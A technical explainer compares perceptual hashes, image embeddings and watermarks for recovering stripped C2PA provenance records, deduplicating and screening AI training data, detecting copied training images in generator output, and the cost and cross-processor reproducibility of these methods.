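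Ofcom's new rules under the Online Safety Act leave out client-side scanning because, it said in November 2026, it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". Section 121 of the Act allows Ofcom to order a company to use accredited software to find abuse images, including in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force in September 2026, but by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool.

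### Recovering a stripped provenance record

In a provenance service, the references are images that someone has chosen to register. For the press agency's handshake photograph, the C2PA process works as follows:

1. The agency's software computes a fingerprint of the photograph, which can be a perceptual hash or an embedding.
2. It writes the fingerprint and the name of the algorithm into the photograph's signed record, and stores a copy of the record in a repository.
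3. Someone posts the photograph on a platform that re-encodes it and removes the record.
4. A reader's software finds no record, computes the fingerprint of the posted copy with the same algorithm and sends it to a lookup service.
5. The service returns any record whose fingerprint is close enough, and the software checks the record's signature.

The signature proves who made the record, but not that the posted copy is unchanged. C2PA calls this kind of link a soft binding and does not allow it to replace the hard binding, the cryptographic link to the exact file.

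In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved algorithms contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. Among the fingerprints, ISCC was the only open standard that also worked for audio and video. Most of the other fingerprints were proprietary.

The released versions of SSCD and the ISC21 winner, the two best copy detectors in the October 2026 benchmark, are not available for commercial use because their developers trained them on data licensed only for non-commercial research. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore recommend DINOv2, which has a permissive licence. To reduce the risk of inversion, they also recommend keeping raw embeddings on the server and putting only a keyed code or an arbitrary identifier in the signed record.

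#### Watermarks and fingerprints together

The other way to recover a record is an invisible watermark, which hides a key in the pixels that points directly to the record. Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark has to be added before publication, so it can't be used for photographs already in circulation. Demand for watermarks is likely to grow because the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. For systems on the market before August 2026, this requirement took effect on 2 December 2026.

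Kazempourradi and colleagues added the TrustMark watermark to their registered product photographs and applied the same edits as before. TrustMark carries 100 bits, of which 61 hold the key and most of the rest correct errors. The watermark alone recovered the right key from 62% of the altered copies. The next table shows how much each fingerprint added. Its last column gives the share of watermarked images that, before any other edit, no longer matched the fingerprint of the unmarked original.

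| Fingerprint | Succeeded alone | Either succeeded | No longer matched after watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 76% | 78% | 9% |
| SSCD | 68% | 72% | 17.7% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 61% | 69% | 5.7% |
| Keyed projection of DINOv2 | 51% | 66% | 21% |
| PDQ | 49% | 64% | 0.3% |
| ISCC code | 47% | 66% | 62.0% |

If the TrustMark watermark and the DINOv2 fingerprint had failed independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 85% of copies. The actual figure was 69%, because both failed on many of the same edits, including large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, and screenshots. The watermark did better than the fingerprint with added noise, text and simulated rephotographing. It did worse with borders, meme layouts and a rotation of 5 degrees, which shift the image relative to the grid that TrustMark's decoder uses.

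The combined figure would change with a different watermark. In a separate test, TrustMark's bits were barely more accurate than random guesses after a crop to the middle 70% of each side, like the one in the handshake example. Another watermark, WAM, still had 96% of its bits correct after a crop to 50%, but it carries only 32 bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues work for a company that sells provenance software, but the company did not develop any of the methods tested and has no commercial relationship with their developers.

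The 69% also doesn't measure the accuracy of a service that tries the watermark first and the fingerprint second, because a wrong key could end the search before the service checks the fingerprint. TrustMark's decoder reported a valid key for 2.7% of altered images that contained no watermark, because its error correction can turn random bits into a valid codeword. A service can catch almost all such errors by checking whether the key is registered. If false keys were random and 10 million of the 2⁶¹ possible keys were registered, a false key would match a registered one about once in 230 billion attempts.

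Adding a watermark moved the ISCC code of 62% of images past the match threshold, probably because of the border trimming that also makes the code easy to evade. When the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked originals, the ISCC code's detection rate on altered copies fell from 47% to 19%. A service can avoid this problem by adding the watermark first and then fingerprinting the version it publishes.

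### Cleaning training data

Developers of AI models compare images to remove near-duplicates from a training collection, to search it for illegal images, and to check whether a finished generator reproduces pictures it was trained on.

#### Near-duplicates

Removing near-duplicates from training data saves computation and makes an image generator less likely to memorise a picture. In a 2022 description of how it prepared the data for DALL·E 2, OpenAI reported that an early version of the generator sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly. These were mostly simple graphics with many near-copies in the data, such as the same clock showing different times.

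Comparing every pair of images was impractical, because a collection of 500 million images has about 125 million billion pairs. OpenAI instead sorted the images into about 1,000 clusters by their embeddings and compared only images in the same cluster. In a test on part of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those split between clusters. Repeating the process with five different clusterings found 97%.

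OpenAI removed about a quarter of its training images. Human judges slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on the remaining images, and a search no longer found any reproduced training images.

A false match matters much less in filtering training data than in upload screening, since it usually removes only one picture among millions. The developer can therefore set a lenient threshold, unless the pictures differ in ways that the model needs to learn. Examples include *FineVision*'s charts, which share a template but have different numbers, and would also include a series of clocks showing different times.

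#### Illegal images

Developers trained several well-known image generators on LAION-5B, a collection of nearly 6 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of child sexual abuse images in the collection. Viewing or storing such images is illegal, so he worked with hashes and embeddings.

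Thiel first used PhotoDNA to check entries that a classifier supplied with the dataset had rated as very likely to be unsafe. Thiel then searched for other entries with CLIP embeddings similar to those of the known images. This search could find images that were on no hash list. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

That is about one suspected entry per 1.8 million links, but the true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and hash lists are incomplete. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and other partners.

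Checking a collection before training is much more useful than checking it afterwards, because deleting an entry from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Screening also has to be repeated when the hash lists grow, because the new hashes may match images that passed an earlier check.

#### Copies in a generator's output

To find copied training images, a developer can search the training collection for close matches to each generated picture. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) used SSCD to compare pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion with 12 million of its training images. About 1.9% of the generated pictures had a similarity above 0.5 to a training image, a level at which the researchers often saw copied objects or backgrounds. The true share could be higher, because they searched only a small part of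 the training data.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used a much stricter definition in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They generated 175 million pictures from the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and looked for nearly exact copies. To compare two pictures, they divided each into 16 tiles and took the largest pixel distance between corresponding tiles, so that a shared plain background would not make different pictures match. They found copies of only 109 training images.

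The two results are compatible because SSCD can match a picture that reuses one element of a training image, while the tile distance requires almost the whole picture to be the same. Which measure is appropriate depends on whether the developer is worried about reused elements or about leaking a complete private photograph.

### Cost, storage and reproducibility

Hashes and embeddings are quick to compute. Kazempourradi and colleagues timed the computation on a rented machine with eight processor threads and one graphics card, excluding the time to open the image files.

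| Method | Time per image | Cost per million images | Stored size per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 31 ms on one processor thread | $1.29 | 32 bytes |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 2.0 ms on the graphics card | $0.66 | 1.5 kilobytes |
| ISC21 winner | 8.3 ms on the graphics card | $2.81 | 1 kilobyte |

PDQ's reported cost is twice DINOv2's because the price includes a graphics card that PDQ doesn't use. The same researchers priced watermarking on a four-thread machine without a graphics card, where a million PDQ hashes would cost about $0.37.

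For most services, the cost of computing hashes matters less than other costs, such as reviewing false matches. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each match, three false matches cost $1.50, which is more than the cost of computing a million hashes with any method except the ISC21 winner's. A slightly more accurate method can therefore save money even if it takes several times as much computation.

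Storage differs more. A registry of a billion images would need 32 gigabytes for PDQ hashes, which fits in the memory of one large server, but about 1.5 terabytes for DINOv2 embeddings. The keyed projection of DINOv2 also takes only 32 bytes per image, but it lowers the detection rate. The researchers did not measure how long it takes to search a registry of this size.

#### Hashes that differ between processors

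A service may compute a hash on a server and compare it with one from a phone, so both devices should produce the same hash from the same file. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this by hashing the same 200 files on an AMD server and an Apple laptop. PDQ, pHash, Blockhash and the ISCC code each gave identical bits on both machines for every file.

Two older hashes gave different values on different processors, because they rely on filters whose rounding errors depend on the processor. The wavelet hash differed on 14% of the 200 files, by up to 31 of its 64 bits. The Marr–Hildreth hash, which describes edges, differed on 89%, and for 23 files the values were too far apart to count as a match. Organisations that share a hash list should avoid both hashes or agree on one exact implementation.

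Embeddings also differed slightly, but the cosine similarity between the two versions was always at least 0.99986, too close to affect most match decisions. If software turned those embeddings into 256-bit codes using random directions, even the largest difference would flip only one or two bits on average. That would rarely change the results of a service that compares codes by distance, but a service that requires identical codes would miss some matches.

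### When to use a hash first and an embedding second

Saving computation is a weak reason to run an embedding only on images that the hash doesn't match. Even if PDQ matched 500,000 of a million images, skipping DINOv2 for them would save about $0.33. Running the hash first matters more when a hash match and an embedding match lead to different actions.

A match with a vetted hash list can justify blocking an upload to a platform immediately. An embedding match is better suited to a review queue, because it may come from a heavily cropped copy or from a different picture of a similar scene. Embedding matching also requires embeddings of the reference images, which only an organisation legally allowed to hold the originals can create. For abuse images, most platforms would have to rely on a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) to create them.

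Using both methods also makes evasion harder when a match by either one is enough, because an attacker may then have to crop the picture as well as perturb it. The combined false-match rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates, so a service with a fixed limit on false matches has to make each threshold somewhat stricter.

For training data, removing exact or nearly exact copies first saves work. If they make up 30% of a collection, only 49% of the image pairs remain for a more demanding comparison. Thiel's study shows another use, with a hash used to find a few certain cases and an embedding used to search for related images around them.

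A provenance service has less reason to start with a hash, because many of the copies it receives are cropped or rotated and it needs the embedding for those anyway. If the image has a watermark, checking that is a better first step, because a registered key identifies a single record. The service can then use the embedding for copies whose watermark is missing or damaged.
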